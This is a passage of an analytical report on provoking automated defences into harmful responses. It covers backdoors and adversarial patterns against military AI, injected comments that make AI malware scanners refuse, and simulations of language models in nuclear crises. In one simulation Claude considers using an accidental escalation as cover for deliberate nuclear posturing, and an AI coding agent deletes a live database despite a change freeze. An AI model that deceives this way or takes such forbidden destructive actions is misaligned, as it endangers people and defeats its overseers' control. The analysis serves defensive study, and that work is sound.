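In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal analysis of countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) distinguishes wasted fire from wrongful strikes by the provoker's intent. A provoker who only wants to disperse the deployer's fire does not care whether a weapon shoots at a bus or a tree, as long as it misses the provoker's tank. To make the weapon kill civilians, a provoker must induce a specific error, which is harder.

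People can still die when the provoker only meant to divert fire. Kwik cites the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Presumably the British wanted to protect their military sites and did not want the homes destroyed.

A provoker may also try to make a weapon generally unreliable, which is easier than causing one specific error. The deployer may then stop trusting the weapon and withdraw it from the battlefield. Rusert similarly expects that a company would abandon a detector that kept raising false alarms.

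### Steering a weapon towards civilians

In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when they rotated it. People saw a turtle, but the researchers had designed its surface to contain features that the classifier associated with rifles.

Kwik imagines the same technique in a war. An automated gun guards the perimeter of a base. At a nearby market, a provoker hands out bags printed with a pattern that the gun's software mistakes for a weapon. The gun shoots villagers carrying the bags, and local people turn against the deployer, which may have to withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise reliable guns to quieten the criticism. The provoker would have carried out the political strategy that Kydd and Walter describe without firing a shot.

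The scenario is hypothetical. The provoker would have to find a pattern that works on that particular gun, at real distances and in changing light, probably without being able to test it. However, Kwik cites a demonstration outside the laboratory, in which the Chinese company Tencent made passing Tesla cars switch on their windscreen wipers by hiding a pattern in a roadside screen's broadcast.

Planting a backdoor through the training data would give a provoker more control. Kwik points out that the deployer's weapons are likely to share one model, so the same trigger could affect all of them. The provoker would need some access to the data, but developers may provide it unintentionally by using public datasets or outsourcing image labelling.

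A provoker could also exploit a safeguard meant to protect civilians. If a weapon cancels its attack when it detects too many civilians near the target, a pattern on the roof of a military compound would protect the compound by making the weapon detect dozens of people who aren't there. The malware authors who planted requests for weapons advice did much the same to AI scanners. Kwik doubts that the false civilians would count as illegal human shields, because no real civilians are in danger, but accepts that there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

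### Who has the attacker's duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places its strictest duties on whoever carries out an attack. The attacker must check that the target is lawful, refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take all feasible steps to reduce that harm. If a provoker has tricked the deployer's weapon, each side could call the other the attacker. Kwik worries most that neither side would then take these precautions.

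Kwik proposes deciding the question by what the provoker intended or could reasonably foresee. The table gives the result for each aim.

| What the provoker wants the weapon to do | Does the provoker take on the attacker's duties? |
|---|---|
| Hit the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and the provoker breaks the ban on attacking civilians |
| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if harm to people or property is reasonably foreseeable |
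| Become less accurate in general | Yes, if such harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Ignore the provoker's soldiers | Generally no |

A pattern that makes a weapon detect tanks that aren't there could therefore be lawful in an empty field but unlawful in a crowded town. Timing also matters, because someone who activates a backdoor on a busy street can foresee exactly whom the weapon will hit, unlike someone who corrupts its training data months before the deployer uses it.

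Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement by legal experts on the law of armed conflict, the attacker's duties would pass to a hacker who intends a weapon to strike indiscriminately, but apparently not to one who only foresees that it will. Kwik would include both, because even a careful deployer may be unable to notice the manipulation before the weapon fires. Neither text is binding, and no treaty deals specifically with such countermeasures.

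A provoker who does not count as the attacker still has some obligations. For example, Kwik says nobody may use a countermeasure when it is blatantly obvious that the weapon will go on a rampage in a crowded street. But the provoker would not have to weigh less obvious harm to civilians against the military benefit.

In every case, the deployer must monitor its weapons, intervene if they endanger civilians unexpectedly, and make them resistant to manipulation. The provoker's breach of the law doesn't excuse the deployer from these duties, but they extend only to manipulation that the deployer could foresee and identify. On Kwik's account, a state that recklessly approved a weapon trained on unsafe data would be easier to fault than one that took every reasonable precaution and still missed a sophisticated backdoor.

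### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested how language models behave in simulated military crises. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that models could still influence the assessments and options leaders see.

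An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had eight simulated nations interact over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one of five language models played all the nations. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the nations chose from 27 actions, and runs started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, and the study found no predictable pattern in when they escalated.

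Jensen and colleagues asked many more questions but did not have the models play through extended scenarios. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and the share that recommended nuclear use was below 2% for every model.

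The result most relevant to baiting is that wording changed some models' recommendations. Some versions of a scenario added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. A provoker might use a false intelligence report to get similar statements into a model's briefing. The experiment does not show how a model would treat such a report if other evidence contradicted it.

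The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A provoker would find it harder to rehearse an attack on such a system than on a fixed rule, but the deployer may be advised to make a nuclear threat on one run and to show restraint on the next.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closest to testing a false provocation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. It disclosed the replacement to that player but showed the opponent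 only the action.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Players sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. In one case, Claude noted that its opponent did not know an escalation had been accidental, and reasoned that this might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and no player ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines appeared to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. If the effect is real, a provoker could benefit from making a crisis look urgent.

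None of the three studies tested deliberate baiting. In Payne's study, the accidents were random, and the player responsible could have admitted to them. If an attack were forged, the accused country would truthfully deny responsibility and might not be believed. A direct test would let a third player stage an attack in another country's name, then compare the victim's response with its responses to a real attack and to no attack.

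The simulations also reveal little about the danger of two systems responding to each other faster than people can intervene. The models chose their moves in rounds or answered single questions, so the results measure how readily a model escalates. The models were general-purpose chatbots, which differ greatly from the software in an air-defence battery, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Newer versions have replaced most of the models tested, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

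## Who is blamed when an automated defence harms bystanders

In Kwik's imagined market shooting, the deployer loses local support only if the villagers blame it for the deaths. They might instead blame whoever handed out the patterned bags, or treat the shooting as an accident. A provoker who wants to discredit a deployer therefore depends on whom people blame.

### Blame for civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

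In 2004 a young Iraqi told the *New York Times* that American soldiers hit only civilians when they fired back at their attackers, adding, "This is why Iraqis hate the Americans so much." The speaker admired the insurgents and knew they had fired first, but still blamed the Americans. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) quotes this remark and tests whether Iraqis in general punished the side that killed civilians.

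The researchers used weekly records from Iraq's 104 districts between February 2004 and February 2009, including 168,730 insurgent attacks. For each side, they counted the civilians killed in fighting and left out sectarian murders. Whether a stray bullet hits a passer-by is largely luck, so after allowing for local conditions, they could treat changes in these deaths as close to random. They expected that when the American-led Coalition killed civilians, angry residents would stop giving it information about insurgents, which would make attacks easier. They also expected that when insurgents killed civilians, residents would share more information and attacks would fall.

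The table shows how insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents changed in the following week for each civilian killed. One method used changes from week to week, and the other compared districts with similar recent histories of violence.

| Who killed the civilian | Week-to-week changes | Matched districts |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | +0.003 | +0.160 |
| Insurgents | −0.017 | −0.019 (may be due to chance) |

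Both methods give results in the expected direction, but their estimates of the reaction to Coalition killings differ by a factor of about 60. For the median Coalition incident, which killed two civilians, the matched comparison implies about 0.9 extra attacks in the next week in a district of average size, while the week-to-week method implies about 0.015. The study is therefore much better evidence that Iraqis reacted than of how strongly they reacted.

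The reaction also depended on local loyalties. In the matched comparison, attacks in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, rose more than twice as much as they did nationally after killings by the Coalition, and did not clearly fall after killings by insurgents. People there seem to have punished the side they already opposed.

Attack counts measure blame only indirectly, since attacks could also rise because insurgents wanted revenge. Condra and Shapiro favour their information-based explanation because the two-sided pattern appeared in shootings and roadside bombings, which tip-offs can help prevent, but not in rocket fire or suicide attacks. They did not separate Coalition killings that insurgents had provoked from other Coalition killings.

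*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) measured attitudes more directly, through a survey of 2,754 men in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strongest. Interviewers asked the men for their opinion of four policies, such as prison reform, that both sides had publicly endorsed. Some men heard that the Taliban had proposed the policy, some that foreign forces had, and the rest heard no name. If a policy was more popular with the Taliban's name attached, the difference indicated support for the Taliban. The survey used this indirect method because asking Afghans outright whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous and might have produced dishonest answers.

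The men also reported whether either side had harmed them or their families in the past year. Those harmed by ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force, supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for ISAF. In an earlier version of the study, *Support for Combattants* (2011), harm by ISAF shifted opinion towards the Taliban more than harm by the Taliban shifted it towards ISAF, by 0.42 standard deviations on the survey's scale. The 95% range ran from 0.03 to 0.81, so the difference could be very small or quite large.

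The earlier version also compared the survey with ISAF's own records, which attributed 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban. Yet slightly more of the men surveyed reported harm by ISAF than by the Taliban. The discrepancy probably arose partly because the survey counted damaged property, which ISAF did not record systematically. Some villagers may also have blamed ISAF for injuries from Taliban bombs, reasoning that the bombs would not have been there without ISAF. Inkstick's *the blame game part i* describes a similar problem for governments, which often take much of the blame for terrorist attacks they failed to prevent. A deployer can apparently be blamed even for damage that the other side does with its own weapons.

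Hanson cautions in *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan* that the causation could be reversed if people blamed unclear incidents on the side they already disliked, but adds that the researchers offer substantial evidence against this.

An apology and compensation may win back some support. ISAF typically paid about $2,500 to a family it had harmed, and Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) report suggestive evidence that its efforts to make amends reversed much of the shift towards the Taliban. But only 16% of the people ISAF had harmed said it had approached them afterwards, and those it approached may already have differed from the rest.

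### Confidence in machines and anger at them

Most experiments on how people react to machines have examined everyday decisions. In these cases, people may lose confidence in the machine, become angry at what it did, or blame the organisation that used it, but these reactions do not always occur together.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of confidence, in which about 2,400 people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Some forecasts concerned the success of business students, and others ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task.

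People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model beat the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes had no statistically significant effect on people's confidence in themselves.

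These studies suggest that users will abandon a defence after a run of false alarms, even if it works better than the alternative. A provoker who wants the defence switched off may only need to make its errors visible. But the mistakes in these studies harmed no bystanders, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask whether anyone deserved blame.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues measured outrage at hiring discrimination in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because they received lower ratings early in the hiring process. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the ratings, and half that a human resources specialist had. Among 770 people, average outrage at the discrimination was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, seemingly because people thought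 the algorithm was less prejudiced.

The benefit to the company was less clear. In another experiment, before people heard about any discrimination, their outrage at the company scored 24 out of 100 if it used an algorithm and 11 if it used a human. After they heard about it, the scores were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. But when participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly, at 54 compared with 60. People were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. These mixed judgements of the company matter more here than outrage at the decision itself, because legitimacy concerns the deployer.

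The finding about prejudice is also uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people that found the opposite, even though Bigman worked on both projects.

More recent findings also conflict. According to the literature review in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), one experiment found that people blamed an automated driving system less than the human sharing the controls when both made mistakes. Another found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In a third, describing an AI failure as a moral violation made people judge the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

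*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. They rated only these two, so the result does not show how much they would have blamed the company that supplied the system.

### Why the findings differ

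The experiments' results differ partly because they involve different kinds of wrongdoing. Discrimination seems worse when it comes from prejudice, so people may be less angry at a machine that discriminates if they think it cannot dislike anyone. People judge a bad forecast by the forecaster's competence, which good intentions do not improve. They may therefore see an automated defence that harms bystanders as less malicious but also less reliable than a soldier.

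If so, automation helps some provokers more than others. A group that wants the population to see the deployer as cruel might do better to provoke human soldiers than an automated defence. A group that wants the deployer to withdraw its automated weapons, or a platform to drop a filter, could benefit from people's impatience with machines that make mistakes.

People also differ in whether they think it makes sense to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that this attitude was the most important factor in whether participants blamed AI systems. Someone who thinks only people can be at fault may look for a person or company to hold responsible.

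A more basic difference between the wartime studies and the experiments is that people in a war usually have a side. Participants had no history with Bigman's invented company, whereas many Afghans already saw ISAF as an outsider. Users who already distrust Meta are probably more like the Afghans than those participants, which may be why some assumed political bias when Meta suspended the No Kings account.

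*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses a model by Malle and colleagues that links blame for an unintended outcome to whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. Under this model, people could blame a deployer for unintended harm from a baited response, even if everyone agreed that the provoker had started it.

### Exposing the provocation

None of the experiments described above told participants that an outsider had deliberately tricked the machine into causing harm. A suitable test would describe the same suspended account to everyone, vary whether a person or a program had suspended it, and tell only some participants that false reports had set off the suspension. Comparing their answers would show how much blame participants shift to the provoker, and whether they shift less when the deployer uses a program instead of a person.

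The closest evidence concerns human armies. *How Do Civilians Attribute Blame for State Indiscriminate Violence?* (Pechenkina, Bausch and Skinner, 2019) used a survey in Ukraine, where separatist rebels had regularly attacked government positions from residential areas. According to Pechenkina's article for Good Authority, the survey asked 2,022 people what they thought when they saw a destroyed apartment building in the city of Slovyansk. They could answer that shelling a residential area is a crime even if the army was responding to rebel fire from there, or that one should consider whether the army was responding to such fire before blaming it.

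People who had experienced bombing in the previous year were 50 percentage points more likely to call it a crime regardless. Among residents of Donetsk province, all of whom lived near the fighting, the gap was 20 points. The Donetsk comparison is probably fairer, but it rests on few people, because only 7% of the whole sample, or about 140 people, had experienced bombing.

Exposing a provocation may therefore influence onlookers much more than victims. If the same is true of automated defences, proof that false reports caused a suspension might reassure a platform's other users without satisfying the activist who lost an account. Such proof would do less to stop a provoker who is trying to recruit the victims. However, the survey's respondents answered a question about a general principle, and the survey did not measure how evidence of a particular provocation changed their opinions.

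Researchers disagree about how much publicity can achieve in a war. Condra and Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, argue that publicising the harm insurgents do to a population can reduce support for them. They report that even telling people their country suffers more violence than its neighbours can do this. Lyall, Blair and Imai are more doubtful about Afghanistan, where the Taliban had caused at least 80% of civilian casualties since 2008 without losing much support among their followers. Both views could be right if publicity mainly persuades people who have not yet taken a side.

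Publicity can also hurt the deployer. Customers who are told that a stranger caused a lockout by entering five wrong passwords learn that the rule was easy to abuse. By the standard of duty and ability, some might then blame the deployer more than if they had thought the lockout was a random fault.

### False claims of having been baited

If provocation excuses a harmful response, a deployer has a reason to claim provocation whether or not it happened. Governments already use this argument. Pechenkina cites Russia's representative at the United Nations, who defended the bombing of Idlib in Syria by saying that terrorists must not be allowed to use civilians as a human shield. The Syrian and Russian offensive there had killed 300 civilians in five weeks. In 2014 the Israeli army publicised its discovery of Hamas rocket launchers inside a school.

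These examples show that governments expect the excuse to work, but not that their claims were false. Even a true claim may not justify the response. Pechenkina suggests that a competent government might knowingly attack residential areas if its own supporters live elsewhere and will accept that the rebels provoked the attack.

The deployer of an automated defence can easily claim that someone provoked a harmful response, because it usually holds the only records of what triggered it. Without evidence, that claim should count for little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20% of harmful responses were provoked and the rest were the deployers' own mistakes, and that deployers claim provocation in 90% of the provoked cases and 40% of the mistakes. True claims then make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all cases and false ones 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so a claim has only a 36% chance of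 being true. If letting outsiders check the records cut the 40% to 5%, that chance would rise to 82%.

Companies may be more reluctant than governments to blame a provocation, since doing so means admitting that strangers can control their systems. Meta blamed its own software for the No Kings suspension and did not say whether abusive complaints had contributed to the mistaken removals in Albania. No deployer was caught inventing a provocation in the platform and network cases described so far. The Albanian case suggests that a company might keep quiet about a real one, and its users would then blame only the company.

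## Why adjusting the alarm threshold is not enough

A deployer that keeps taking the blame for harmed bystanders might require stronger evidence before its defence responds. This can work well against accidental false alarms, but much less well against a provoker, who can manufacture the evidence.

### When a response is worthwhile

A small decision model, made up as an illustration and using invented numbers, shows the difficulty. An alarm goes off, and the deployer has to decide whether to respond. Three quantities matter:

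- p is the chance that the alarm is a real attack.
- L is the loss if the deployer ignores a real attack.
- D is the harm done by responding to a false alarm, whether bystanders or the deployer suffer it.

Responding is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the harm it does:

pL > (1 − p)D

This is the same as p > D/(L + D). If L is 100 and D is 20, the deployer should respond whenever p is above 20/120, or about 17%.

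The value of p depends on where the alarms come from. Suppose that in a typical week r alarms come from real attacks, f are ordinary false alarms and b are baited. Then

p = r/(r + f + b)

With one real attack, one ordinary false alarm and no bait, p is 0.5. Responding to an alarm prevents an average loss of 50 and does an average harm of 10, so the deployer should respond.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses essentially the same rule for a state that isn't sure who launched a cyberattack against it. If the state's loss from hitting an innocent party is set to 1, it retaliates when its benefit from retaliating exceeds the chance that the suspect is innocent. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a military coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. The voting rule has to balance credible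 deterrence against the risk of escalating by mistake.

Many real detectors start with a much lower p. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches both, and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000, still produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Even without a provoker, responding to every alarm would be worthwhile only if ignoring an attack did at least 50 times as much harm as a mistaken response.

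### How baiting changes the choice

Now suppose a provoker adds eight baited alarms a week to the original two. The chance that an alarm is real falls to 0.1. Responding to an alarm prevents an average loss of 10 but causes an average harm of 18, so the deployer should ignore the alarms. The table shows the combined loss and harm over a week.

| Policy | Cost without bait | Cost with eight baited alarms |
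|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 20 | 180 |
| Ignore every alarm | 100 | 100 |

If the deployer keeps its old rule, it makes nine harmful responses a week instead of one. If it adapts, it spares the bystanders but misses the real attack. Adapting limits its loss to 100, which is still five times its loss before the baiting began. The government in Carter's model could avoid a harmful response by holding back, but if the deployer holds back, it also ignores a real attack.

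The provoker needs fewer than eight alarms. After four, the deployer does equally well by responding or ignoring, and a fifth makes ignoring the better choice. Tools that flood a detector with alarms can produce far more than five in a second.

Improving the detector helps little against bait. Even if the deployer eliminated ordinary false alarms, one real alarm and eight baited ones would give a p of only 11%. A stricter setting can even lower p. Suppose it removes 80% of ordinary false alarms but misses 20% of real attacks. Without bait, p rises from 50% to 80%. But if a provoker copies the signs of a real attack closely enough to get all eight baited alarms past the stricter setting, p is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 8), or 8.9%. That is lower than the 10% under the old setting, because the change removed some real alarms and none of the bait.

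The dilemma arises even when nobody is provoking the defence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

People may also give up on an alarm sooner than they should under the model. Axelsson cites studies suggesting that most operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. In the example, responding to alarms is still the right choice by a wide margin at that rate. Axelsson found no equivalent experiments with computer security staff. *Locks and Alarms*, a textbook chapter on physical security, reports that radar operators perform worse once more than about 15% of alarms are false.

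The same chapter describes a false-alarm threshold that many police forces use. After typically three to five false alarms from one address in a year, they will not send a car until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the building. This saves police time, but a burglar who sets off the alarm a few times beforehand can expect a slower response to the break-in.

### Responding at random

A deployer could make its defence less predictable by responding to only some alarms, chosen at random. Whether this discourages a provoker depends on three more quantities: q is the chance that the defence responds, H is what the provoker gains from a response, and k is the cost of producing a trigger. Baiting pays when

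qH > k

If a trigger costs the provoker 1 and a response is worth 20 to it, baiting is worthwhile whenever q is above 5%. To stop it, the deployer would have to ignore more than 95% of alarms. Even if the baiting then stopped, the deployer would lose an average of 95 a week from missed attacks and 1 from mistaken responses, for a total of 96, which is barely better than the 100 it would lose with no defence.

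Lowering H or raising k works better than adjusting the threshold. If H fell below 1, or k rose above 20, baiting would not be worthwhile even against a defence that responded every time. A deployer might lower H by making responses milder or easier to reverse, and raise k by making triggers harder to fake.

Random non-response also weakens deterrence against ordinary attackers, who want to avoid a response. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which the attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. The defender sees a warning signal after 75% of attacks, but also 25% of the time when there has been no attack. Attacking therefore raises the chance of a signal by 50 percentage points, and the attack is unprofitable only if the defender retaliates after more than two-thirds of signals. The numbers come from a different model, but the conflict is general.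 A high response rate deters ordinary attackers but also attracts provokers, who want a response.

Choosing at random between two good rules weakens the defence less than ignoring alarms at random, because both rules are still designed to detect real attacks. Research on strategic classification, which studies people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, has examined this option. According to *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), randomness is never a good idea in ordinary classification, but it can help when people alter their data in this way.

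*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) tested random selection between classifiers on three datasets, covering houses, borrowers and card fraud. For each case, the system picked one of two decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no rules) at random. People knew both trees but not which one would be applied to them. At the level of gaming difficulty where randomising helped most, it raised accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points over the best single tree. It made no difference when gaming was so easy that everyone could do it, or so hard that nobody would.

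Unlike a loan applicant, a provoker wants an unfavourable decision, but similar reasoning should apply. If a trigger satisfies only one of two rules, the chance of a response falls to 50%, so a response worth 20 to the provoker is worth 10 on average. That would discourage a provoker whose trigger costs 12, as long as a trigger that satisfies both rules costs more than 20. It would not discourage the use of triggers that cost 1, such as a wrong password or a false report.

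Keeping a single rule secret offers only temporary protection. In the card-fraud data, Geary and Gouk found that a hidden rule did at least as well as the random pair at first, but worse once people had pooled about 100 observations of its decisions. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) also chooses at random when deciding which security alerts to investigate. It assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities behind the defender's choices but not the choice made in each round, so the attacker learns nothing more by watching earlier rounds. In 2001, Patton and colleagues had proposed randomly changing a detector's matching method, though they expected attackers to adapt.

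### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the deployer knows how many alarms are bait, but a real deployer has to estimate this from past alarms, and the estimate will lag behind events. A provoker could bait the defence until the deployer stopped responding, wait until the deployer trusted the alarms again, and start over. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites work by Nguyen and Yadav in which attackers benefit from deception but defenders can reduce that benefit by learning. Learning probably helps most when the deployer finds out afterwards which alarms were bait. If its staff record every baited alarm as an ordinary mistake, they may just learn to distrust the detector.

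The model also uses a single average for D, although a provoker can choose when and where a response will do the most harm. Isolating a spare laptop might cause a harm of 1, and isolating a payment server a harm of 200. With L still at 100, the deployer should isolate the server only if the chance of a real attack is above 67%, so using one threshold for every machine would be a mistake.

Bystanders may bear most of the harm, which gives the deployer less reason to adapt. Suppose they suffer 90% of D and the deployer considers only its own share of 2. With eight baited alarms, a response still appears to prevent an average loss of 10 at an average cost of 1.8. The deployer would keep responding, while bystanders suffered 162 of the 180 units of harm each week. National censors whose filters cut off innocent users are in a similar position.

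A deployer might instead set a lower threshold for sources with a bad record, but this gives a provoker a reason to impersonate them. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate whoever is more aggressive and easier to identify, because the defender will readily blame that party. Their example is the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics opening ceremony, in which, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. The attackers' purpose was to escape suspicion, but someone who wanted North Korea punished could have done the same.

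Finally, some provokers gain nothing from the response itself and instead want the defence to miss a real attack. *Locks and Alarms* describes a thief who sets off a gallery's alarm on a stormy night and hides while the guards search. Half an hour later the thief sets it off again. This time the guards stay where they are, and the thief goes in.

Something similar happened at the National Gallery in Athens in January 2012. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the man arrested for the theft said he had deliberately set off alarms without entering the building, and that the only guard on duty disabled at least one of them. He went in through an unlocked balcony door at about four in the morning. Jhala (2021), in *Greek police recover Picasso and Mondrian paintings stolen nine years ago*, also reports that the alarm had been set off several times to mislead the guards, and that the theft took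 seven minutes.

Random non-response would help a thief like this. In the example, five baited alarms are enough to make ignoring the alarms the right choice. At 1 each, they cost the thief 5 in total, which is worth spending if the missed attack is worth 50. Reducing the provoker's gain from a response makes no difference, because the thief doesn't want a response. Reducing D, the harm done by a mistaken response, does help. If D were only 1, the deployer should keep responding until there were more than 99 baited alarms a week, and producing that many would cost the thief more than the theft was worth. Making triggers more expensive has the same effect.

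In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) simulated staff guarding an industrial plant against an attacker who had a fixed budget to divide between real attacks and feints, which are attacks meant only to raise alarms. A feint used either a tenth or half as much of the budget as a real attack, and this difference affected the results. They also tested software that temporarily made some new alerts less noticeable so that staff could finish inspecting the current one.

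This software reduced the risk by up to 20% in the standard set-up. But when feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks, the risk rose steadily with the share of feints, and the software no longer helped once feints made up more than 80% of attacks. When feints cost half as much, the attacker did the most damage by using feints and real attacks in roughly equal numbers, and the overall risk was lower. Huang and Zhu chose the costs themselves and based their model of the staff's attention on psychological research, so the 80% figure may not hold for a real control room.

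## Response policies that resist baiting

Several policies make triggers harder to fake or responses less harmful. All of them have drawbacks, and most create a new weakness that a provoker can exploit.

### Verifying the trigger

Spoofing works only if the defence acts before it confirms where a trigger came from. For network traffic, confirmation can mean waiting for a complete handshake, which a forger normally can't finish. The deployer has to make this check, because victims can't protect themselves. Bock and colleagues found nothing that a user or server could do to stop an attacker from turning a national filter against them. The server may not receive the forged request at all. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many machines can pass it along, and an attacker can set it so that the packet crosses the filter but expires before reaching the server.

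A handshake check misses attacks that never complete a handshake, and it does not reveal whether a computer has been hijacked. However, hijacking a computer takes far more effort than forging a packet.

When a report about someone triggers the response, the equivalent check is a second source. Christopher Kolenda, who commanded an American task force in Afghanistan, describes American units acting without one in War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. Local people fed the units false intelligence to settle scores with rivals. One victim was an elder who had fought the Soviet army and strongly supported the American presence. After a rival invented accusations against him, US forces hunted him, and he began a deadly insurrection.

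A second source would have helped only if it had not also come from the rival. Two detectors that read the same log count as one source, as do 5,000 complaints from accounts that one person controls. Waiting for independent corroboration delays the response to a real attack, and a determined provoker may fake both sources.

For AI scanners, Fetterman recommends treating text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis that blames scanners for feeding the beginning of a file straight to a language model. A scanner could instead examine the code without its comments and inspect the comments separately. A comment addressed to an AI model is suspicious in itself, but it should only prompt a closer look. If the scanner treated every such comment as proof of malice, a provoker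 could get a harmless file blocked by adding one.

A refusal should also prompt a closer look, because it reflects the model's training and is poor evidence about the file. The next check should preferably be one that can't refuse, such as running the file in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer that records what the file does. A second language model is a weaker choice, since planted documents that make one model refuse often work on others. Sandboxes are slower, and a provoker could try to fill the queue.

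Deployers can also make refusals depend less on wording. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different opening remarks. All three refused one request and carried out the other. The researchers propose judging a request by its technical content, including how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that could do and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. Under such a policy, a provoker could not cause a refusal just by adding a hostile sentence. But an attacker could split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The researchers also did not test the policy against bait.

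### Limiting the harm

Verification sometimes fails, so the response also needs limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that a named person authorises in advance for software to take alone. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software can't take any other action without approval, even an urgent one. For example, software could block a network address on its own if the block expired automatically. It could isolate a live server only if the organisation had tested a way to restore it automatically.

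Ghanem's article reports no new experiments, so the evidence for this scheme is indirect. One supporting case is a 2025 accident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a trial, despite instructions declaring a freeze on changes. A stored snapshot made it possible to recover the data.

A defence that uses the smallest sufficient response might try ending a suspicious session before locking the account, or blocking one connection before isolating the whole machine. This reduces what a provoker gains from each trigger, but a real intruder may have other ways in and keep working. A provoker can also repeat the bait to push the defence towards harsher steps, particularly if the deployer escalates after a set number of alarms. Requiring a new kind of evidence for each step would make this harder.

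Expiry times limit how long one trigger can cause harm. They give little protection if the victim's own traffic restarts the timer, as in Iran and Kazakhstan. A safer rule would count from the original trigger and require new evidence for an extension. Even then, expiry does little when triggers are very easy to send, because the provoker can send another. An intruder can also wait for the response to expire.

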